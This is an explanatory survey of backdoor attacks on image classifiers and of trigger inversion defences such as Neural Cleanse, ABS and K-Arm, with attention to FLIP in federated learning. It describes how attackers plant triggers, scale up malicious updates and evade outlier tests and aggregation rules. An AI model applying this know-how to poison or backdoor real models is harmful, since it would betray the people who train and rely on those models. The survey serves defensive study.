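# Trigger inversion defences against backdoors: how they work, how FLIP uses them in federated learning, and which attacks evade them

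## Backdoors, triggers and federated learning

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives the output the attacker chose when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, where a trigger can be as simple as a coloured square in the corner of a photograph. Trigger inversion defences search a trained model for such a trigger and use what they find to expose or remove the backdoor. In federated learning, many participants train one model together without pooling their data. It is unusually vulnerable to backdoors because any participant can tamper with its share of the training. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022) proposed FLIP, a defence in which the honest participants run trigger inversion during training.

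"FLIP" is also the name of an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only the training labels. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) used the name this way in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, and *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) still does.

### The pasted square

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the standard example of a backdoor attack on outsourced training. Training a large network is expensive, so users often pay someone else to do it or download a finished model. A dishonest trainer can copy some of the training images, paste a small mark on the copies, give them a label of the trainer's choice, and train the network on the originals and copies together. The network then learns to predict the usual labels for ordinary images and the trainer's chosen label for images with the mark.

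Gu and colleagues tried this on a detector for US road signs with three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They marked stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note and labelled them "speed limit". The backdoored network's average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. It classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner was enough. Across 90 digit pairs, the network failed to give the planted label to at most 0.09% of the marked digits, and its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

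A buyer who tests such a model on ordinary images will therefore accept it. Retraining does not reliably remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored road-sign network on Swedish signs, as a user adapting a downloaded model would. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while the same trigger lowered the accuracy of a network without the backdoor by only 2.5 points.

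Backdoors resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that an untampered model misclassifies them. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the two using decision boundaries, the borders between the regions of input that a model assigns to different classes. A backdoor attack moves these boundaries during training, whereas an adversarial example exploits the existing ones.

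### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers judge a backdoor by clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. ASR is the share of triggered test images that the model gives the target label, which is the class the attacker chose. It counts only images whose true class is different from the target.

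A classifier might have ten classes, a test set with 100 images from each, and "bird" as the target label. If the model gets 930 of the 1,000 unaltered images right, its clean accuracy is 93%. To measure the ASR, a tester adds the trigger to the 900 images that don't show a bird. If the model labels 855 of them "bird", the ASR is 95%. The tester leaves out the 100 bird images because labelling a bird "bird" is not a success for the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report one poisoning attack that failed completely but still registered 10%, because a tenth of the images really were birds.

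Backdoors commonly send marked inputs from every class to one target label, but Gu and colleagues also trained a digit classifier to label each marked digit as the next one up, so that a marked 3 became a 4. A backdoor can also respond to a single source class, as in the stop-sign attack. Both variants make a defender's search harder, because no single change to the input sends every class to the same label.

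### Where a trigger comes from, and what it looks like

How a trigger is made and what form it takes are separate properties that are easy to confuse. An attacker can choose a trigger by hand or learn it by running an optimisation to find an input change that a model responds to strongly. Either kind can be a patch, which is a fixed pattern pasted over a small area of every image, or something else, such as a slight warp, a colour filter, faint noise over the whole image or a natural feature of the scene.

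The BadNets square was chosen by hand, but attacks that compute the patch soon followed. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), a paper on trigger inversion, describes one by Liu and colleagues, who computed pixel values that excite particular neurons in the network as strongly as possible. They reached an ASR above 98% with fewer training samples. A3FL, an attack on federated learning, also optimises a small patch. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of federated attacks and defences, ran A3FL with a 5 × 5-pixel square on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes.

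Other attackers abandoned the patch, partly because people notice it. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends every image slightly along one fixed warping field. The field is drawn at random and not optimised against any model, so it belongs with the hand-made triggers. On CIFAR-10 the backdoored network kept 94.15% clean accuracy and reached an ASR of 99.55%. People asked to tell altered images from genuine ones got 28.0% wrong with WaNet and 7.4% with a pasted patch. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) deals with triggers that change the style of a whole picture, much as a photo filter does. In IBA, another attack that Dao and colleagues tested, malicious participants train a generator, a second neural network that produces the perturbation they add to an image.

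| | Patch | Not a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | BadNets: a yellow square | WaNet: a fixed warp; also photo filters |
| Learned | A3FL: a small optimised square | IBA: a perturbation from a generator |

This distinction affects what test results show. A defence that withstands A3FL has handled a learned trigger, but only one in the form of a patch. WaNet's trigger is hand-made, so failure against it is no evidence about how a defence handles learned triggers. Learned triggers also make backdoors harder to distinguish from adversarial examples. Dao and colleagues suggest that optimisation makes the trigger more like natural features of the target class, in which case some of its effect may come from weaknesses the model had before anyone poisoned it.

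Some triggers, such as the yellow square, are the same for every input. Attackers compute a sample-specific trigger anew for each image, usually with a generator. WaNet falls between the two. It applies the same warping field to every image, but the altered pixels differ because the warp moves each image's own content. Some backdoors require no change to the input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, for example, trained a model to label green cars as birds.

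Papers use the word "dynamic" for different kinds of trigger, so it is not a reliable guide to these distinctions. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, uses it for sample-specific triggers. Zhang and colleagues use it for reflections and other non-patch triggers, which they left to future work when they limited FLIP to patches. Dao and colleagues use it for optimised triggers, so A3FL's small square is dynamic in their benchmark, although it would count as static in the FLIP paper. Abad and colleagues also found that most evaluations of defences use simple, visible patches, so the upper left cell of the table holds much more evidence than the other three.

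### What the defender has to work with

A defender usually applies trigger inversion after training, when any backdoor is already in place. Wang, Yao and colleagues assume that the defender has the trained model, a set of correctly labelled clean images, and enough computing power to test and modify the network. Abad and colleagues class nearly 60% of the defences they surveyed as acting after training, and they describe access to clean images as a standard assumption across the field. The defender does not know what the trigger looks like, which label is the target, or whether there is a backdoor at all. The defender usually has no access to the poisoned training data either, and so cannot delete the bad images and retrain the model.

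Wang, Yao and colleagues separate three aims. Detection means deciding whether the model has a backdoor and, if so, which label it targets. Identification means reconstructing the trigger. Mitigation means making the backdoor harmless, either by filtering out triggered inputs or by changing the model so that the trigger no longer works. Progress on one aim does not guarantee progress on the others. A search can find the right label but produce a pattern that looks different from the attacker's trigger, and a defender can train a model to resist possible triggers without deciding whether anyone planted one, as FLIP's honest participants routinely do.

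### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning with phones in mind. The photographs and messages on a phone are good training material, and too private to collect. The participants, or clients, keep their data, and a central server coordinates the training. Federated averaging (FedAvg), the algorithm from that paper, remains the most common way to combine the clients' work, according to Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*. It proceeds in rounds:

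1. The server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current global model.
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data.
3. The clients send back their changed weights, and no data.
4. The server averages the weights into a new global model.

The average gives more influence to clients with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $w_{t+1}^k$ is the weights from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples it holds, and $n$ is the total. A client with 600 images counts three times as much as one with 200. Some researchers count every client equally instead because, as Dao and colleagues point out, a malicious client could exaggerate the size of its dataset.

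Since the data never leave the clients, whoever runs the server cannot check them for odd squares or wrong labels. The server may not see individual updates either, because these can leak private information. McMahan and colleagues note that with one simple kind of text model, an update's non-zero entries reveal exactly which words a user has typed. Some systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the combined result. Many defences cannot work under this protocol. Dao and colleagues, for instance, assume that the server can see each client's full update. FLIP moves the work to the clients, so the server does not need to see individual updates.

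Client data are also rarely i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), which would require each client's set to look like a random sample of the whole. One person photographs dogs, for example, and another photographs receipts. McMahan and colleagues built an extreme non-i.i.d. case from MNIST by sorting the images by digit, cutting them into 200 blocks of 300, and giving two blocks to each of 100 clients, so that most clients held only two digits. A network that reached 99% accuracy after 20 rounds on shuffled data took 229 rounds on the sorted data.

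Uneven data across clients helps attackers, because honest updates then differ so much from one another that a malicious one may not stand out. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list non-i.i.d. data among the conditions that make poisoning easier. Uneven data also makes it harder for a client to look for triggers, because it may have no images from some of the classes it needs to test.

### Planting a backdoor from a client

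A malicious client has more power than an attacker who can only add bad images to a dataset, because it controls its data, its training procedure and the weights it submits. The obvious attack is to run BadNets on a single device, training on triggered, relabelled images and submitting the resulting weights. Averaging weakens this attack. If ten clients take part with equal weight, one client's change is scaled down to a tenth, and honest updates in later rounds remove much of what remains.

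Bagdasaryan and colleagues overcame the dilution with model replacement, in which the client scales up its update so that the backdoor survives averaging. A single submission in one round gave the global model almost 100% accuracy on the backdoor task without reducing its ordinary accuracy. The backdoor then faded gradually as honest training continued. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, model replacement achieved 50% backdoor accuracy with 8 compromised clients, compared with 400 for ordinary data poisoning.

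A single-shot attack is confined to one round. Zhang and colleagues define it as an attack in which each malicious client takes part only once, though there may be several such clients. In a continuous attack, malicious clients take part in every round until training ends. Zhang and colleagues start both kinds of attack after the global model has converged, because a model poisoned from the first round may never become accurate.

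A defence that stops a single-shot attack can fail against a repeated one, and vice versa. Dao and colleagues tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 using a hand-chosen patch, with malicious clients returning over 300 rounds in the repeated attack. Trimmed mean, a rule that discards extreme values before averaging, held the single-shot attack to an ASR of 0.8% but let the repeated attack reach 82.6%. The single-shot attack's enlarged updates are conspicuous, while the small updates in the repeated attack look much like honest training. Krum, which keeps the update closest to its neighbours, allowed an ASR of 75.8% for the single-shot attack and 5.1% for the repeated one. Dao and colleagues attribute Krum's single-shot result to the enlarged malicious updates lying close to each other, which leads Krum to pick one of them.

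*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) treats repeated poisoning as the more realistic threat because it requires no privileged access to the training process. The strength of repeated poisoning depends on how often malicious clients take part. Zhang and colleagues placed four malicious clients among the ten in each round. Dao and colleagues gave the attacker a tenth of all clients and drew ten clients at random each round, so about one per round was malicious.

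## Searching a model for a patch trigger

A defender with a trained image classifier and some clean images can test each label by looking for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign every image that label. For most labels the change has to be large because it must override what the image shows, but a small mark is enough for a backdoor's target label because the attacker trained the network to respond to one. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, uses optimisation to find the change for each label and a statistical test to identify labels whose change is unusually small.

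### Mask and pattern

Neural Cleanse describes a possible trigger with two quantities. The pattern $d$ is a full-size image that holds the trigger's colours. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original pixel there. Stamping an image $x$ gives

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot d$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and a value of 1 replaces it completely. A pixel of brightness 100, with a mask value of 0.25 and a pattern value of 200, becomes 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 200 = 125. A pasted square only needs mask values of 0 and 1. The search allows the values in between because gradient descent works by small adjustments.

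To test a candidate label $y_t$, the defender takes a set of clean images $X$ and solves

$$\min_{m,\,d}\ \sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $f$ is the model and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives $y_t$ a low probability. Minimising it favours a trigger that works on all the images. The L1 norm $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask values, so a solid 4 × 4 square has a norm of 16, and minimising it favours a trigger that covers little of the image. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two aims, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the run so that the model keeps classifying more than 99% of the triggered images as $y_t$. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

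The search runs once for every label, since any of them could be the target. A ten-class model yields ten triggers and ten mask norms.

### The outlier test

How small is suspiciously small depends on the images and the network, so Neural Cleanse compares the labels with one another. Suppose the ten runs end with these norms:

92, 88, 101, 95, 12, 97, 85, 104, 90, 99

The median is 93.5. The distances from it are 1.5, 5.5, 7.5, 1.5, 81.5, 3.5, 8.5, 10.5, 3.5 and 5.5, and the median of those distances, the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 5.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 8.15, which would estimate the standard deviation if the norms followed a normal distribution. A label's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by this figure:

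$$\frac{|12-93.5|}{1.4826\times 5.5}=\frac{81.5}{8.15}\approx 10.0$$

Neural Cleanse flags a label when its index exceeds 2 and its norm is below the median, so it flags only this one. Using medians helps because one extreme value hardly changes them. With the mean and standard deviation, the value of 12 would increase the spread it is measured against, and its score would drop to about 2.9.

Now suppose the attacker's trigger needs a mask with norm 89 instead of 12. The median is still 93.5, the scaled MAD becomes 7.41, and the target label scores 0.6. The smallest norm is 85, which belongs to a clean label and scores 1.1. The test flags no label, although the backdoor may work as well as before.

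Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored models. Four had been trained with the BadNets attack to respond to a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face recognisers backdoored with Trojan Attack, which uses larger patches designed to excite neurons in the model. All six had a label with an anomaly index above 3, while the clean versions of the same models stayed below 2. The test also wrongly flagged 23 labels in a model that recognises 1,283 people and one in a model that recognises 2,622.

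The recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images, but they were not always copies of the originals. For the white squares, the search found a similar mark in the same place, usually a little smaller. On the digit model, its mask norm was 12, compared with 16 for the attacker's. For one of the Trojan Attack models, the search found a mark in a different part of the image, with a norm of 311 compared with 3,481 for the attacker's. The network had come to respond to a range of triggers, including this smaller one.

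### What the search takes for granted

The mask of 89 goes undetected because Neural Cleanse is designed for triggers that cover a small area. It also assumes that one trigger works on all inputs, that the trigger replaces pixels, and that few labels have backdoors.

The largest trigger that the search can detect varies with the data. On a set of German traffic signs, Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square until the target label's mask was no longer unusually small, which happened beyond 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% on handwritten digits and 39% on the 1,283 faces. They attribute the differences to the size of mask that the clean labels need, because the target label's mask is compared with theirs. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, found a much lower limit when they tested Neural Cleanse on one type of network trained on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse detected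 every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none that were larger.

The single-trigger assumption fails when a backdoor acts on only one source class. Wang and colleagues therefore search each pair of source and target labels separately, which worked on a digit model with one such backdoor. Several triggers for the same label are less of a problem. When Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, one run found only one of them, but three rounds of finding a trigger and repairing the model brought the ASR of all nine below 5%. A sample-specific trigger is harder to recover because it has no fixed pattern.

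The formula works by replacing pixels, so one mask and one pattern cannot reproduce a warp or a photo filter, whose effect on each pixel depends on the original image. The search may still find another mark that triggers the backdoor, but it won't necessarily be small.

The outlier test also needs most labels to be clean. If five of the ten labels in the example had norms near 12 and the other five near 95, the median would fall halfway between the groups. Every label would be about equally far from the median and score near 0.7. In practice the test failed with fewer infected labels. Wang and colleagues could detect backdoors in at most 3 of 10 digit labels, and on the traffic signs detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 labels were infected. The search still recovered the right trigger for every infected label, so repairing every label avoids this failure.

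### Starting from the neurons

Even with a small patch and a single target, the optimisation can find the wrong trigger. Liu and colleagues planted a yellow rectangle in a CIFAR-10 model with "airplane" as the target. Depending on the random starting point, Neural Cleanse had a 60% chance of finding something close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of finding a wing-like shape, which also makes the model predict "airplane" but needs a larger mask. The method also detected fewer triggers when it had fewer images. For triggers that covered 6% of the picture, the detection rate fell from about 67% with all 50,000 training images to 20% with one image per class.

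ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) starts by testing individual neurons inside the network. It runs a clean image through the model, then varies one neuron's activation while holding the rest of that layer at its recorded values, and records the output scores. A neuron becomes a candidate if some activation level raises one label's score far above the rest on every clean image. For each of the ten strongest candidates, ABS searches for a mask and pattern that bring the neuron to that level while changing the others in its layer as little as possible. Ordinary neurons tend to fail this step because they respond to overlapping parts of the image, so a change that excites one usually excites others too.

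Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models from six datasets, with one image per label. They measured how often the best recovered trigger worked on clean images that the search had not used. On backdoored image classifiers, it worked at least 90% of the time, and usually 100%. On backdoored traffic-sign detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them, the rate fell as low as 77%, compared with 5% on the clean detector. The tests included two photo filters used as triggers, for which ABS searches for an image transformation instead of a mask.

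Liu and colleagues state that these results assume one neuron is enough to raise the target label and the trigger works on images from any class. ABS did less well when Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran it on a more varied collection of models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition organised by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, they report that ABS classified between 62% and 79% of the models correctly, depending on the round. In one model, the neuron that carried the backdoor ranked 134th, so a search limited to the top ten missed it.

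### Choosing which labels to search

Neural Cleanse becomes slow as the number of classes grows. On the model with 1,283 faces, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total, and they estimated that a full scan of the most complicated models would take up to 17 days. Backdoors limited to one source class take far longer to rule out, because the number of source-target label pairs to check grows with the square of the number of classes. At the same speed, checking the 1.6 million pairs for 1,283 faces would take about nine months.

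Wang and colleagues saved time by stopping every search after about ten steps and completing it only for the 100 most promising labels and another 100 drawn at random to estimate the spread. This cut the search from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and still caught the infected label. The shortcut fails if the search for the true target label progresses slowly at first. Shen and colleagues describe a 14-class TrojAI model in which the target label was not among the top five after ten steps, so the shortcut discarded it.

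K-Arm never discards a label just because its trigger shrinks slowly at first. It borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each label, or each pair of labels, is an "arm". K-Arm gives every arm two short rounds of optimisation. It then usually gives the next round to the arm whose trigger is small and has been shrinking quickly, but 30% of the time it picks an arm at random. A clean label may do well at first, but its trigger soon stops shrinking and K-Arm moves on to other arms. At the end, K-Arm compares the smallest trigger with a fixed size limit, so it doesn't rely on most labels being clean.

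Before the search, K-Arm quickly screens out unlikely target labels. Training on triggered images from many classes teaches the network to associate the target label with the ordinary contents of those images too, so the target's score tends to be slightly high even on clean inputs. K-Arm therefore keeps only labels with consistently high scores. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this left 20 labels to search.

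Shen and colleagues compared the methods on 14 ImageNet models, half of them with a patch backdoor that works on every class. Neural Cleanse averaged about 61 hours per model and classified 71% correctly. K-Arm with screening took under four minutes and classified all 14 correctly. ABS also classified all 14 correctly but took more than an hour per model.

Another way to reduce the computation is to stop searching label by label. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, describes a method called STS that looks for a change that makes the model's outputs alike for all images, whichever label they converge on, so the amount of searching doesn't depend on the number of classes.

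### Natural triggers and false alarms

A small mask does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. In some of Liu and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 models, ABS found a mark that caused 80% of other images to be classified as "deer". It looked like antlers, which most deer in the dataset have. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes the same problem with Neural Cleanse, which produced near-perfect triggers for classes that nobody had poisoned, including one for "airplane" that resembled an airplane.

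Researchers disagree about whether flagging a natural trigger, one that nobody planted, counts as an error. Shen and colleagues argue that a model should not be blamed for natural triggers, since some confusion between similar classes is inevitable. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) points out that an attacker can exploit a natural trigger just like a planted one. If one person wears the same unusual glasses in every training photograph, the model may identify anyone wearing them as that person. Wang and colleagues likewise treat a wrongly flagged label as a useful warning that the label is easy to attack. Whether a trigger is natural or planted matters to a buyer who wants to know if a supplier tampered with a model, but much less to someone who only wants the model to resist small patches.

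K-Arm distinguishes planted backdoors from natural similarities between classes by checking for symmetry. If pasting a dog's nose on a cat makes the model classify it as a dog, the two classes are probably close together, and an equally small feature should make the model classify a dog as a cat. A planted backdoor usually works in one direction only, so a trigger for the opposite direction has to be much larger. K-Arm therefore searches for triggers in both directions and favours class pairs whose two triggers differ sharply in size. Shen and colleagues apply the check only to backdoors with a single source class, because they rarely saw this confusion with backdoors that work on every class.

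The table gives the share of models that each method classified correctly in the main comparison, where guessing would give 50%. It covers 3,231 models from the first four TrojAI rounds, which were either clean or had coloured polygons as triggers.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72% | too slow | too slow | too slow |
| Neural Cleanse, stopped early | 71% | 51% | 58% | 55% |
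| ABS | 67% | 62% | 71% | 79% |
| K-Arm (with symmetry check from round 2) | 90% | 89% | 91% | 89% |

"Too slow" means more than eight hours per model. Without the symmetry check, K-Arm with screening averaged 78% over rounds 2 to 4, so false alarms caused much of the difficulty. They also help explain why Neural Cleanse didn't benefit from searching every label thoroughly in round 1, because the longer it searches clean labels, the more small natural features it finds. K-Arm finished first or second on the competition's hidden test sets in all four rounds, but in roughly one in ten backdoored models the true target never ended up with the smallest trigger.

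As another remedy, *Pick your Poison* proposes repairing a copy of the model first and using it to guide the search. The repaired copy should still respond to natural features but not to a planted trigger.

### A better pixel objective

K-Arm changes how it chooses the next label to search, but each search still uses Neural Cleanse's mask and pattern. Tao and colleagues attribute many of the poor results to this way of representing the trigger. The mask's L1 norm is the same for 16 fully replaced pixels as for 160 pixels that are each one-tenth replaced, and they found that Neural Cleanse tends to produce masks full of very small values. The mask and pattern are also multiplied together, so the best value of each depends on the other, and the search often gets stuck.

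In one example, Tao and colleagues searched a clean CIFAR-10 model for a natural trigger that makes it classify planes as dogs. Neural Cleanse changed 725 pixels and succeeded on 66% of images. Many of those changes were faint, but the success rate began to fall quickly when the researchers removed the weakest ones until about 150 pixels were left. Their own method reached 83% by changing 39 pixels.

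They remove the mask and give each pixel two variables, $b_p$ for an increase in its value and $b_n$ for a decrease:

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}\Big(x+\tfrac12(\tanh b_p+1)\,v_{\max}-\tfrac12(\tanh b_n+1)\,v_{\max}\Big)$$

Here $v_{\max}$ is the largest possible pixel value, 255, and "clip" keeps the result within the valid range. Because $\tanh$ levels off at both ends, each of the two terms usually ends up at either no change or the maximum change. A single $\tanh$ running from full decrease to full increase would put "no change" at the steepest point of the curve, where the search is unlikely to stop. A penalty built from the same kind of curve replaces the mask norm and approximately counts the changed pixels.

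On eight pairs of ImageNet classes, again in a clean model, Neural Cleanse's triggers changed about half of the 50,176 pixels and worked on 42% of new images on average. The new objective's triggers changed between 432 and 822 pixels, worked on 62%, and took half the time to find. The new objective helped less with detecting planted patches. Adding it to K-Arm raised accuracy on 300 TrojAI models by 2%, from near 90%.

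Tao and colleagues also tested their new objective on WaNet, the warping attack, using the pretrained models that Nguyen and Tran had released for four datasets. Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices from 1.03 to 1.74 and missed all four models. The new objective gave indices from 2.25 to 3.15 and detected them all, although it cannot represent a warp either. They explain that the networks had learned to respond to low-level features of the warped images, such as curly lines, which a small patch can imitate. A patch search can therefore expose a non-patch trigger when the network has learned a small substitute for it. Four models with one hand-made trigger are too few to show how often that happens.

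### Few images, or no access to the weights

Neural Cleanse, ABS, K-Arm and Tao and colleagues' method all use the network's gradients, so the defender must have its weights. They also need clean images. DeepInspect, an early method covered in the 2020 review, doesn't need clean images because it first reconstructs training data from the model. It was faster than Neural Cleanse on complex datasets, but appeared to detect backdoors less reliably.

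*DeBackdoor* (2025) needs no access to the model's weights. The defender only sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, with little data and no other models for comparison. It searches for triggers by simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a candidate and keeps those that improve it. It also accepts some changes that make the candidate worse, less often as the search goes on, which helps it escape local optima of the kind that trap Neural Cleanse. It outputs a trigger, a target label and an estimated ASR. In tests on eight attacks, five network architectures and five datasets, DeBackdoor outperformed detectors that had fewer restrictions. It can still only find a trigger that resembles one of its candidates.

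### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Abad and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors, UNICORN and BAN, on sets of ten poisoned models. The detectors caught successful BadNets attacks across different network types. They also caught AdvDoor, whose trigger is an adversarial perturbation that the attacker computes once and adds to every image. They missed Narcissus, which also uses a learned trigger but poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. The results for AdvDoor and Narcissus come from CIFAR-100, because neither attack worked well enough on MNIST to be worth detecting. Detection was slightly better on ResNet-18, which belongs to the network family that researchers use most often to develop defences.

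Researchers still use Neural Cleanse as a standard check. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents a backdoor that stays inactive in a pretrained image model until someone fine-tunes the model, runs the same search for each class and the same kind of MAD test. It adds only a penalty on ragged masks to the loss.

Some newer backdoors add a hidden branch to the network's structure instead of changing its weights, so they survive even when the owner retrains the model from scratch on clean data. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) survey these attacks in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* and conclude that trigger inversion rarely deals with them. One of their examples, ImpNet, enters the model during compilation and responds only to an extremely specific binary pattern in the input. Gradient descent can't work towards this pattern because a partly correct one has no effect. TrojAI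 switched from patches to structural backdoors in its fifteenth round, in 2024, so K-Arm's scores from the first four rounds are not evidence of how well it would do on those models.

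## Removing a backdoor once a trigger has been recovered

A defender who has recovered a trigger can activate the backdoor by adding the trigger to clean images with known labels. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of repairing the six backdoored models from their Neural Cleanse tests. They filtered out inputs that affect the network the way the trigger does, pruned the neurons the trigger excites, and retrained the network to give correct labels even when the trigger is present. This retraining, called unlearning, worked best.

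### Filtering, pruning and unlearning

Filtering and pruning both start from the neurons in the network's second-to-last layer. Wang and colleagues ranked these neurons by how much the recovered trigger raises their activation. The top 1% alone were enough to produce the backdoor's effect. In the traffic-sign model, their average activation was 43 on clean images, 270 with the recovered trigger and 304 with the attacker's, so the two triggers affected the network in much the same way.

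The filter rejects any input that pushes this average above a threshold. When the threshold was set to wrongly reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered images on the four BadNets models, but 4.3% and 28.5% on the two Trojan Attack models. The recovered triggers activated the neurons in those two models only about half as strongly as the attacker's triggers did. Filtering also leaves the backdoor in place, so Wang and colleagues suggest using it only until the owner can repair the model.

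Pruning sets the highest-ranked neurons to zero, one by one, until the model stops responding to the recovered trigger. In the traffic-sign model, removing 30% of the neurons reduced the ASR to nearly 0% and lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points. Far more than the top 1% had to be removed because other neurons can also carry the backdoor. One face recogniser had only 160 neurons in the layer, and pruning them lowered its clean accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead reduced the ASR to below 1% on all four BadNets models and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

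Pruning failed on a model backdoored with the Trojan Attack. With 30% of the neurons removed, the recovered trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the attacker's trigger still worked on 87.3%. A real defender would have only the recovered trigger to test with, and so would have concluded that the repair had largely succeeded.

To unlearn the backdoor, Wang and colleagues usually took a tenth of the training data, added the recovered trigger to a fifth of those images without changing their labels, and trained the model on this set for one pass. They repeated the repair with the attacker's trigger in place of the recovered one, and again with only clean images. All ASR figures below are for the attacker's trigger.

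| Model | Clean accuracy, before and after unlearning the recovered trigger | ASR before | ASR after: recovered trigger | ASR after: real trigger | ASR after: clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.5% → 97.7% | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 96.5% → 92.9% | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| YouTube faces | 97.5% → 97.9% | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.1% |
| PubFig faces | 95.7% → 97.4% | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% |
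| Trojan Attack, square | 70.8% → 79.2% | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 71.4% → 78.8% | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Ordinary retraining left the backdoor almost intact in the BadNets models, so removing it depended on using the recovered trigger. In the Trojan Attack models, ordinary retraining removed most or all of the backdoor even without the trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest that this attack depends on a few finely adjusted neurons, which ordinary training easily resets.

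Unlearning triggers for labels that Neural Cleanse had wrongly flagged lowered clean accuracy by less than 1 point. A false alarm therefore does little harm if the response is unlearning.

### Class distance

Because repairing a clean label costs so little, a defender can skip detection and train the model to resist small triggers between all its classes. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Model Orthogonalization*, base this approach on class distance, the size of the smallest trigger that turns class $s$ into class $t$:

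$$\lVert s\to t\rVert=\min_T\ \mathbb{E}_{x\in s}\,\lVert T(x)-x\rVert$$

Here $T$ is any change that makes the model classify images of class $s$ as $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those images. In practice, the distance is estimated as the smallest mask norm from three runs of the Neural Cleanse search, each using 100 images and aiming for a trigger that works on 90% of them. The distance from $s$ to $t$ usually differs from the distance from $t$ to $s$.

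A clean model can have very small distances between classes. In an ordinary ImageNet model, Tao and colleagues found that a mark of about 205 pixels, roughly the area of a 14 × 14 square in a 224 × 224 image, made the model classify more than 90% of turtles as birds. Making it classify dogs as cats took a larger mark, although dogs and cats look more alike. They conclude that the model relied on low-level features that mean nothing to a person. A small distance is therefore a weakness even in a model nobody has tampered with.

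Class-distance hardening enlarges these distances by repeating four steps:

1. Choose a pair of classes.
2. Search for the smallest trigger in each direction, from the first class to the second and back.
3. Add the triggers to images of the two classes, keep the correct labels, and train the model on them.
4. Record how much the distances grew, and use this to choose the next pair.

The process stops when clean accuracy has fallen by a preset amount. Training both directions together keeps the decision boundary from moving back and forth. When Tao and colleagues trained one direction at a time, the distance from airplane to deer shrank for a while as the distance from deer to airplane grew. To save time, they chose pairs with a scheduler, based on K-Arm, that favours the pairs whose distance is growing fastest. The distance from bird to horse rose from 37 to 61 in 38 iterations, while the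 distance between deer and horse hardly grew. On one CIFAR-10 model, the scheduler cut training from 120 minutes to 30 with nearly the same gain.

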